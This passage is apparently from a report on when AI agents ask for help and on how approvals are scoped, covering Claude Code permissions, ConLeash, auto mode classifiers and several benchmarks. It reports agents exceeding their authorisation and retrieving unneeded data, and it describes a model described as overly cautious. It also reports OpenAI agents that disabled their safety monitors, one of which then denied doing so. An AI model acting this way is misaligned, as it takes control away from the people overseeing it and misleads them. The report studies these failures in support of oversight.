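The exponent gets closer to 1 with every added dimension. The table shows the resulting number of questions if the bound's constant factors are set to 1.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, over 1 million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
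| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |

The number of questions grows quickly with the number of features because the agent needs an answer near every state it might meet. If an answer covers a tenth of each feature's range, 10 answers cover one feature, 100 cover two, and 10 billion cover ten. These figures come from a worst-case bound, and a real robot would probably need far fewer questions because it meets only a small part of the possible states. Plaut and colleagues also expect that starting from existing data would help a lot. Even so, an irrelevant feature in the approval measure can add a great many questions, and including several just in case can make the robot ask almost constantly.

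An agent that asks for help also needs some assumption about what one answer implies for other states. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier proof that without local generalisation, no agent that asks only occasionally can be sure of avoiding catastrophe. For example, an agent might have to choose between two buttons, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. If it can learn nothing about the next pair of buttons from advice about this one, it has to ask about every pair or guess.

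Local generalisation isn't enough by itself either. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, in the worst case an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never causes one. Their positive result, like the later one, requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known class of rules simple enough to learn from limited data.

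### Similar situations that need different answers

Local generalisation fails when the right action changes abruptly. In the X-ray example, suppose that a doctor ignores spots up to 3 mm wide and orders a biopsy for larger ones, and that ignoring a larger spot raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. For spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, the assumption requires L to be at least 0.2/0.1 = 2 per millimetre. For spots of 3 mm and 3.001 mm, it requires at least 200, and no finite L works for every pair. If the description also records whether a spot exceeds 3 mm, as 0 or 1, any two spots on opposite sides of the limit are at least 1 apart, and an L of 0.2 is enough.

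Plaut and colleagues argue that the agent only needs to find the distance to the nearest state on its list, without explicitly knowing L or having the right description. But the distances still have to come from a description in which the assumption holds, so someone or something must have accounted for the 3 mm limit.

The agent also gets no warning when the description is poor. L appears in their bound on regret but not in their bound on questions, and it doesn't affect the distance at which the agent asks. If the description hides an abrupt change, the agent becomes more dangerous without asking more often. For example, if the river valve is 20 m from a valve that the supervisor approved, and the measure includes only position and fill level, the river valve scores 0.92, the same as a harmless valve.

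Approvals often have abrupt limits. If a permit expires at 17:00, the robot may open a valve at 16:59 but not at 17:01, yet a kernel with a length scale of one hour gives these two times a similarity of 0.999. Exact rules therefore seem best for checking the task, the person and the expiry time, and similarity for physical quantities such as temperature or the amount of residue. Some physical changes are abrupt too. Plaut gives the example of a car that comes within inches of a collision, which is in almost the same situation as a car that crashes, although only the crash is irreparable. He considers the mathematical representation of this difference an open problem.

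### Who chooses the measure

Engineers who know the site can set the length scales by hand, or software can fit them to past decisions. Fitting works only if the data distinguish the effects of the features, and the robot's log of forty cases doesn't. A similarity measure that ignores position fits the log perfectly, and so does one that ignores fill level. The second would let the robot open a full tank near an approved one.

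Nobody can set a length scale for each pixel in a camera image. Designers usually have a neural network turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then measure distances between embeddings. The network's training determines which differences between images are preserved in the embeddings.

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) examines networks that predict the outcome of a robot's action. Some of these networks responded too weakly to the action, so for an action unlike any in the robot's data, they predicted an outcome that resembled familiar ones. The prediction was badly wrong, but a detector that compared it with past outcomes did not flag it. Training the network to respond more strongly to actions improved detection and made the robot's plans safer in several vision-based tasks, though it gives no guarantee against other kinds of change.

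A detector can also recognise that a situation is unfamiliar without being able to tell different unfamiliar situations apart. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) examined a fixed embedding in two simulated tasks with images altered in several ways. The altered images were easy to distinguish from normal ones, with a similarity of at most 0.5, but any two kinds of alteration had a similarity of between 0.95 and 0.99. This would be a serious problem for a robot that asks for help, because the answer to one question could make it less safe in a different situation. Suppose it asks whether to open the valve on a tank in unusual lighting, and the supervisor says yes. If a leaking tank has nearly the same embedding, the robot will treat the leak as familiar and open that tank's valve without asking.

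### Whether agents notice that they should ask

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. In experiments so far, detectors have fallen well short of this.

The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is an obvious test case for asking for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Plaut (2024) let such an agent ask a supervisor for help. Its results consistently improved, but when the decision to ask was based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. The internal state didn't appear to represent the coin. Since the coin's position had never mattered in training, these methods would not have detected anything unusual about a level with the coin in a new place.

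Plaut reports a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Some established detection methods, including one that compares several networks, did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. In the two best methods, which were simple, the agent asked either whenever its preferred action had a low probability or with a fixed probability at every step. The second method works because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin, and missing it does no harm. At a drain valve, the harm would come before the robot had any sign that it was lost. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

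Language models produce probabilities that could serve as a warning, but designers can't treat them as the actual chance of being right. Plaut and co-workers tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often the model was right, but it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, especially in more capable models. Suppose a model gives its right answers a probability of 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8. Asking for help below 0.85 would catch every mistake, but treating 0.8 as a 20% risk in the cost rule for asking would give the wrong result. Designers therefore have to set the threshold using test cases.

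*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one. The small model keeps updating an estimate of its chance of success and hands over the task when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. The paper proves that the method's performance depends on how accurate the estimate is, and in its simulations the method fails when the estimates are poor.

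When nobody is available to ask, an agent can stop. Plaut summarises a 2025 experiment in which 12 language models could quit during 144 simulated tasks with software tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Average change in safety | Average change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
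| The agent must quit if it can't rule out harm or lacks the information to act safely | +0.40 | −0.03 |

This is a large safety gain for a small loss of helpfulness, and the commercial models gained even more safety, 0.64 on average. But the experiment had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so something other than the option to quit may have caused the gain. It also used only one set of tasks.

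More recent tests measure whether agents ask at the right time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes or contradicts information in programming and database tasks so that the agent can't finish without asking. Agents rarely asked when they should have. The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, rewards an agent for finding the gaps and penalises needless questions. An agent that resolves all 3 gaps in a task but asks 50 questions scores only about 0.11 out of 1, because just 6% of its questions were useful. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved its judgement about when to ask.

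High scores on such tests can mislead. *DelegationBench* (2026) uses 156 scenarios to test whether agents' decisions to act or ask match those of human labellers. It found that a policy can score well while ignoring what has changed between situations, which is the mistake that leads to over-transfer. Scores also changed with the wording of the question. Every model tested asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, so a robot that correctly answers questions about when to ask may still act without asking.

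A model can be trained to judge when to ask for help, and that judgment can carry over to new software. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trained a model on eight software services to choose between acting, asking and refusing, then tested it on an email service that was not among them. The model chose correctly in 85% of cases, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to act too readily, and 76% for GPT-5.5, which was too cautious. This result is encouraging, but the model still chose wrongly in about one case in seven.

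### When the mentor is wrong or absent

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be just as careless. They also assume that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state, but a real supervisor gets tired, changes her mind or misreads a gauge.

A supervisor's mistake can spread to similar cases. If the supervisor wrongly approves opening one valve, the robot may also open 30 others that are similar enough. Shorter length scales would limit the damage but make the robot ask more questions. For dangerous actions, designers could also require a second person to confirm an answer before the robot applies it to other valves.

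An agent that asks for help sometimes doesn't get an answer in time. The Mars rover in the SafeMDP test could travel 20 m before receiving new instructions from Earth, so it had to judge slopes by itself. Plaut recommends that an agent act cautiously while it waits, for instance by doing nothing or following a simple fallback policy.

He also describes a 2026 result, with Sarah Liaw, for an agent that has no mentor. At each step the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns a positive reward in fully familiar situations but might do great harm in very unfamiliar ones. The agent tries its policy only within a limited distance of familiar situations and stops wherever the results are bad. If situations arrive independently and rewards never change abruptly, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches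 zero.

This agent learns from its own mistakes, so it is suitable only where mistakes near the familiar region do little harm. The river valve doesn't meet that condition, because one wrong opening is a disaster however familiar the valve looks. Abstaining also has to be safe, and at a tank with rising pressure it isn't. For a relief valve, the designers have to decide in advance what the robot should do if nobody answers its question.

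## Writing down the scope of an approval

Before work starts, the supervisor can also write down what the robot may do. A separate program then checks each action the robot proposes against these terms and blocks any that don't match. The policy may have learned that one approval covers the whole site, or that whoever stands beside a tank is in charge. Neither mistake can make the robot open a valve without approval, because the written terms determine what the approval covers. Industrial permits and the permission rules that now govern many AI agents work this way.

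### Permission rules in a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to its documentation, the language model, Claude, proposes actions, and the surrounding program enforces the rules. A user's instructions influence what Claude attempts but don't change what the program allows.

Suppose Claude proposes `npm test`, a command that runs a software project's tests. The user can refuse, allow it once, or allow it and not be asked again about `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. The program can save this rule for the project's repository, the folder that holds its files and their history. Each kind of approval holds some features fixed and lets others vary.

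| Approval | What may vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Nothing | The exact action, on this occasion |
| File edits for a session | The time within the session | The session, and the edits shown in the prompt |
| An exact command, saved for a repository | Session, date, task, and folder within the repository | The repository and the full text of the command |
| A family of commands, such as `npm test *` | All of these, and the text after the opening words | The repository and the opening words |

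Unlike the tank approval, a saved rule doesn't have to stay within one task. If a user allows a command while fixing a bug, Claude can run it again a month later for another purpose. This matters little for commands that run tests, but more for commands that delete things. Approval for file edits ends with the session, so it usually stays close to the job that prompted it. What an approval covers can also change with the software. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed a saved command as permanent for one project directory, but by the end of October the approval applied anywhere in the repository.

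The position of the asterisk determines which commands a rule allows. In Git, the program that keeps a project's history, `git log *` allows only the command that displays the history, while `git *` allows every Git command, including those that change it. To keep users from granting more than they realise, Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the choice would allow. Otherwise the user has to approve the single action or write a rule by hand. When a user gives lasting approval to several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five. An approved test command can then run regardless of what comes before it, but the other parts still need their own approvals.

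The program checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is narrower. If the industrial site used this order, a rule denying every valve on the east side would keep valve 12 shut, even if another rule allowed opening that valve. Exceptions are awkward because someone has to rewrite the prohibition, but nobody can weaken a prohibition by adding an approval, and an organisation's deny rule holds whatever its employees' own settings allow.

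Deny rules also apply more broadly than allow rules written in the same form. An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current folder, whereas a deny rule for `secrets/**` covers every `secrets` folder at any depth below the current one. If a path leads through a link to another file, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the path and the file, but a deny rule applies if it matches either. When a user opens somebody else's project, its deny rules apply immediately, but its allow rules apply only after the user has accepted the folder as trusted. All three choices fit the earlier argument for sharing prohibitions more freely than approvals.

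The permission mode determines how the program handles an action that no rule matches. In Manual mode, the program asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. For locked-down scripts, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends a mode in which only pre-approved tools run. In auto mode, the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

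Rules that match a command's text do not capture its effects, so Anthropic recommends adding a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, however it is written. A padlock on the valve would be the equivalent on the industrial site.

### Offering several widths at once

Many agents also use outside tools, such as email or file search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Approvals for these tools are often cruder. If a user chooses "always allow" for a search tool while the agent is looking for prices in a sales folder, the agent can then use that tool to search the whole home directory. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that lets the user choose from several scopes for an approval.

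ConLeash first reduces each call to a short description,

φ = ⟨l_in, l_out, τ, E⟩.

Here l_in is where the data come from, l_out is where they go, τ records whether they are sensitive, and E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. Some values are broader than others. A single file lies within its folder, and the folder within the local computer. The paper calls the resulting structure a lattice. An approval for φ′ covers a new call φ if

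l_in ⊑ l_in′, l_out ⊑ l_out′, τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′,

where ⊑ means "is the same as or narrower than".

Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in one project folder. If the agent reads another such file there, the call matches the approval and runs. If it searches the home directory, l_in is too broad, and if it deletes a file in the project folder, E contains an effect the user never approved. In both cases ConLeash asks the user.

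The description is a state abstraction built for approvals. With six kinds of location, two sensitivity labels and five possible effects, there are 6 × 6 × 2 × 31 = 2,232 descriptions with at least one effect. Calls that share a description get the same answer unless a rule also names particular files or folders. When ConLeash asks about a file such as `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, it can offer approval for that file, for its folder, or for everything under `src`. It can also offer to widen one of the description's four parts and leave the others unchanged. The user's choice becomes a rule. Generalising from one case to others is still necessary, but the person who gave the approval now does it, with the candidate scopes on the screen.

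Unlike Claude Code, ConLeash resolves conflicts between ordinary rules by applying the narrowest one that covers the call. If the narrowest rules conflict, the user decides. Valve 12 would open under this method. Users can also state firm prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients, and no approval overrides these. To enforce them, ConLeash tracks sensitive data from step to step. If an agent compresses a sensitive file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as sensitive, and ConLeash blocks the email even though the user had allowed both tools.

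Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, with a total of 3,538 steps. It made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. It caught all 1,440 calls that went beyond an earlier approval and 341 of the 356 that broke a firm prohibition. They then replayed 50 sessions recorded by working developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 boundary crossings in those sessions, while ordinary "always allow" permissions caught none.

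These figures are less impressive than they look, because a language model wrote the test sequences and the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to identify the crossings in the real sessions. The results show that the program applies its definition reliably, which is useful, but not that the definition matches what users care about. A language model also describes each call, which took 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for checking the rules. It sometimes described similar calls inconsistently, which caused needless questions.

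In a small study, 16 people used both ConLeash and a conventional prompt. They gave lasting approvals in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional prompt, and every lasting approval in ConLeash had a limited scope. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and 13 had said beforehand that they normally chose "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, so limiting what that click grants seems worthwhile. But the buttons people choose are weak evidence of whether their choices would stop a harmful action.

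### When users write the rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured that protection directly. In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, such as booking an airport ride. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task, and included buying $12 travel insurance, reading bank transactions and posting publicly about the trip.

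The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

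| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

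Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Of the group's 245 overreach actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "automatic" rules allowed only 15. The other 199 came back as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them (67%), compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps people who had written rules felt already protected, but the study can't show why they approved more. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

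People may have wanted some of this overreach. All 31 people in the rule-writing group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as did 30 of the 34 in the group asked to approve each action. But the rule-writing group also had the highest approval rate for each of the other six actions. Yan added some participants to that group after random assignment had ended, though the original sample gave a similar result. The larger doubt is whether people would make the same decisions if the money and messages were real.

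Participants were reluctant to commit partly because the categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the insurance. But breadth doesn't explain all of the reluctance. Both actions that read private information were overreach, and "never" would have stopped them without hindering the task, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Yan suggests building narrower rules from repeated decisions, so that after several approved messages to one person, the software proposes a rule for that person alone. ConLeash's graded options work in a similar way. A supervisor may likewise find it easier to set a sensible scope while looking at a particular tank than to write rules for the whole site in an office.

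### Listing the changes an agent may cause

Yan's categories describe effects instead of commands, so a working version needs a way to recognise them. In the study, each action had a fixed category. Yan also built a classifier that uses a language model to read a tool's name and description. On 100 tools it had not seen, the classifier agreed with human labellers on the main type of action for 90%, but on the full set of labels for only 69%. In a simulation using all 120 labelled tools, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Yan considers the classifier too unreliable to serve as a security boundary by itself.

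In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), Alex Turner proposed writing approvals in terms of effects. Turner's agent has a list of allowed changes to objects and is penalized for any other change it causes. The agent assigns probabilities to what each object is, and the penalty is proportional to how much probability an action shifts in ways not on the list. For example, turning something that was 90% likely to be a vase into something that is 90% likely to be shards incurs a large penalty unless the list allows vases to become shards. Each allowed change is one-way, so permission to turn A into B isn't permission to turn B back into A.

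Turner compared this agent with an ordinary one in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where both earned rewards only for reaching a goal quickly. The ordinary agent broke over 80 vases. With reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the list finished every level without breaking any. However, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a deny rule.

The list can also miss damage that leaves an object in the same class. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still classed as a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty. The method can also be too restrictive, because the agent may try to stop people from making unlisted changes too. Turner calls such an agent "clingy". A program that checks only the agent's own proposed actions does not create this incentive, which is a good reason to write approvals for actions rather than for the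 state of the world.

A reader of the post objected that such lists would be impractically long. To let an agent paint any tile any colour, the designer has to list red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and so on. With n colours that makes n(n − 1) entries, or 90 for ten colours. Ten entries would be enough if they formed a ring, from red to blue to yellow and eventually back to red, but the agent might then have to apply nine coats of paint to reach a given colour.

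The same reader suggested a way round this, and Turner's post describes a version of it. The list can use learned embeddings instead of named kinds of object, so that the penalty for a change depends on its distance from the nearest listed change. A few examples of painting then lower the penalty for other painting. But this brings back the problem that the list was supposed to remove. The reader asked how an agent that learned to reverse colour changes on tiles would know not to reverse them on traffic lights, where turning red to green is very different from turning green to red. Turner agreed that he didn't see how to expect sensible generalisation there.

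A wildcard solves the tile problem without learning. The single entry "any tile, from any colour to any colour" covers every colour change but only for tiles, so it doesn't apply to traffic lights. This works because people already have a word for tiles. The system must still recognise a tile, which will require a learned classifier if the input is a camera image. Where no convenient word exists for the situations that belong together, the designer has to use a very long list or a learned measure of similarity.

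### What written terms can guarantee

Suppose the site writes down the tank approval in full. The robot may open a drain valve if the tank is empty, the task is cleaning, the order comes from the supervisor, the time is before 17:00 and the drain leads to the treatment plant. The terms don't mention the valve's position, so position may vary. If every command to a valve must pass through the checking program, and the gauges and records are correct, the robot can't open a valve outside these terms, whatever its policy has learned. The supervisor can read the terms and withdraw them. In Claude Code, when a user removes a rule, the change applies from Claude's next action, even mid-task.

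These terms also stop the robot at the river valve, even if nobody has recorded where that drain leads, because a blank entry doesn't match "treatment plant". A prohibition on valves that drain into the river wouldn't stop the robot in this case, since a blank entry doesn't match "river" either. Important conditions are therefore safer inside the approval than in a separate list of exceptions, though neither helps if nobody thought about where the drain leads.

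Existing systems can't express all of these terms directly. ConLeash can't allow something only for today, and it can't distinguish colleagues from outsiders when an agent adds people to a meeting. Claude Code's prompts let users approve an action once, for one session or through an open-ended rule, though users can also attach their own checking program, which could check the time.

Purpose is harder to write down. Draining a tank to clean it and draining it to prepare for a pressure test may involve the same valve, supervisor and hour. The program can compare task labels, but someone has to notice that the job has changed and update the label. A Claude Code user can attach a comment, such as a reason, to a one-time approval, but the program only passes it to the model, and the options that save a rule don't accept comments. In the ConLeash study, the few prohibitions the program couldn't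 translate were vague ones like "don't touch my photos". A colleague would roughly understand that and ask about doubtful cases, such as making a backup, but a program that only matches rules can't.

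## Training a model to judge whether an approval still applies

A language model that reads the whole conversation can try to judge whether a vague request such as "clean up the old files" covers a particular deletion. Developers can have a separate model check each action an agent proposes, or they can train the agent to respect the limits of its approvals. With both methods, the supervisor has fewer questions to answer, but a learned judgement about approvals, like any other learned behaviour, can carry over to situations where it doesn't apply.

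### A classifier that stands in for the user

Programmers who have to approve every command soon stop reading the prompts, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. In auto mode, a classifier model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place and decides whether to block each one. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip this check.

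The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. The program removes Claude's messages because Claude might write that the user had implicitly approved something earlier, and the classifier might accept this. It also removes file and web page contents, which could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic put the removed text back, the classifier caught fewer actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for because it had no record of their requests.

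The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unapproved. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the running job with the most similar name. The classifier should block the cancellation, because that job might belong to someone else.

A fast filter first checks each action and errs towards blocking. A slower stage, which reasons before it answers, then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its employees, on real "overeager" actions (in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had approved), and on artificial attempts to leak data.

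| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. The true miss rate for these actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, because there were only 52 cases.

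In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as covering the action. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), but had not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before. The classifier was supposed to prevent this over-transfer of approval. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

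A classifier can also misread an approval when Claude delegates work. When Claude hands part of a job to a second agent, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would. A classifier monitoring only the second agent would therefore treat the whole task as approved, even if Claude had invented it. To prevent this, auto mode also checks the task when Claude hands it over, while it is still clear that the instruction came from Claude.

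### Comparison with human reviewers

By August 2026, the share of prompts that users approved had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

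This is strong evidence that routine prompts offer little protection, though the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The experiment doesn't show that auto mode now misses only 11% of overeager actions, because its commands were clearly dangerous. The 52 earlier cases came from real work, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, whether the action was acceptable depended on what the user had agreed to.

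Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, and the earlier drain valve example shows why. Opening the wrong valve did harm of 10,000, and opening the right one was worth 20. Suppose the approval fails to hold in 1% of cases. A reviewer who misses 86% of bad requests, as the testers did, leaves an expected harm of 0.01 × 0.86 × 10,000 = 86. A classifier that misses 17% leaves 17, which is only just below the value of opening the valve. If the approval fails to hold in 2% of cases, the classifier leaves 34, and the robot should leave the valve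 shut. These miss rates come from programming and might be quite different on an industrial site, where they would have to be much lower before anyone could rely on them.

### Predicting permissions from past decisions

The classifier in auto mode applies much the same standard to everyone, although people differ in what they would allow. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each person's decisions instead. They asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with tools such as banking or travel-booking software. A language model then predicted further decisions from a person's earlier answers, background and attitudes to privacy. It also used suggestions from a second model, which looked for people who had made similar choices.

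| Earlier queries available for each person | Correct predictions | Refusals wrongly predicted as permissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Giving the model one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. But accuracy alone is a poor measure here, because 69% of the decisions in the data were permissions. A program that always granted permission would have been slightly more accurate than the model without any history, even though it would have overridden every refusal.

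When the model made only its most confident predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only about a quarter of the cases and left the rest to the user.

The model isn't accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. When it had the full history, the person would have refused 7.2% of the permissions it granted. By the earlier rule, an agent should act without asking only if p < q / H, so at p = 7.2% the harm H must be less than about 14 times the burden q of a question. That may be true of sharing someone's film preferences, but not of sharing a passport number, let alone operating a valve above a river.

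Some people are also much harder to predict than others. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about finance, shopping or social life. The model was right about this person only 49% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model applied the pattern from one group of topics to the other. The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because it left out every answer in which a participant asked the assistant to check again next time.

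A model that perfectly predicted people's decisions would also reproduce their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time, so an assistant that learned from those answers would share unnecessary data too.

### How often agents exceed their authorisation

A checker matters less if agents stay within their approvals anyway. Two benchmarks from October 2026 tested how often they do so.

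*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The tasks use simulated email, files and other services, and each specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions would go beyond the request. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post from the user's account. The software doesn't block the agent from posting, and the agent can finish the job without posting.

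The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort inside three agent programs, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for one setting of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one setting of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

Defences against attackers would not solve this problem. On matched tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. The prospect of harm did not reliably deter them either. They overstepped in 17.9% of runs when doing so would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

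The researchers built the benchmark's tasks around known failures, so the paper goes too far in claiming that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. On the other hand, they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. The benchmark is better suited to comparing agents than to predicting how often one will overstep in ordinary use.

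Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association held after the researchers adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and subject area. But an agent that asks may already have recognised the limit, so the result doesn't prove that asking prevented the oversteps. The simulated user was also more reliable than many real ones, because it refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

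*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder form of overstepping, in which an agent retrieves private data it doesn't need. If a user asks a banking agent to check a balance, one tool call is enough, but the agent might also fetch the transaction history. The benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, such as banking and healthcare. The requests come in precise, moderate and vague wordings, but the tools needed are the same across wordings.

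The seven models averaged between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many calls as the task required. They made almost no unnecessary calls for precise requests, but 2.7 times the required number for vague ones. The standard was strict, since it counted any call beyond the request's literal words as excess. Human judges considered 93% of the excess calls for precise requests unwanted, and 64% of those for vague ones, so some of the extra retrieval was probably welcome.

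The researchers explain this with a threshold much like the one for asking about an approval. Let c⁺ be the cost of an unnecessary call and c⁻ the cost of leaving out a necessary one. An agent that minimises expected cost makes a call whenever the chance that it is necessary exceeds

c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻).

If leaving out a necessary call is four times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the threshold is a 20% chance that the call is necessary. When a request is vague, many tools have a moderate chance of being necessary, so more of them pass the threshold. The formula fits the results, but that doesn't show that the models weigh the two errors this way.

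In the same benchmark, a list of exactly the tools required nearly eliminated the excess, but when the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. An approval broader than necessary is therefore likely to lead to unnecessary actions. Asking models to justify each planned call increased the unnecessary private data they retrieved by 9%, while asking them to remove calls that the request didn't justify reduced it by 36%. Doing both reduced it by 43%, though the models then left out slightly more of the calls they needed.

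OpenAI disclosed a more serious case in October 2026. Two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One of the agents then denied doing so, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring.

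### Training on tasks that differ only in authorisation

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach an agent to respect its authorisation. In the main task, an agent has to complete a set of jobs, either on its own computer or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions state how many requests it may send, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. An agent that exceeds the limit can get more work done and earn a higher reward.

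Each task has a second version with a higher request limit and everything else the same, including the jobs, tools and scoring. Seventeen requests might exceed the limit in the lower-limit version but be acceptable in the other. An agent that became cautious about all requests would do well on the lower-limit version but leave useful requests unused on the higher-limit one.

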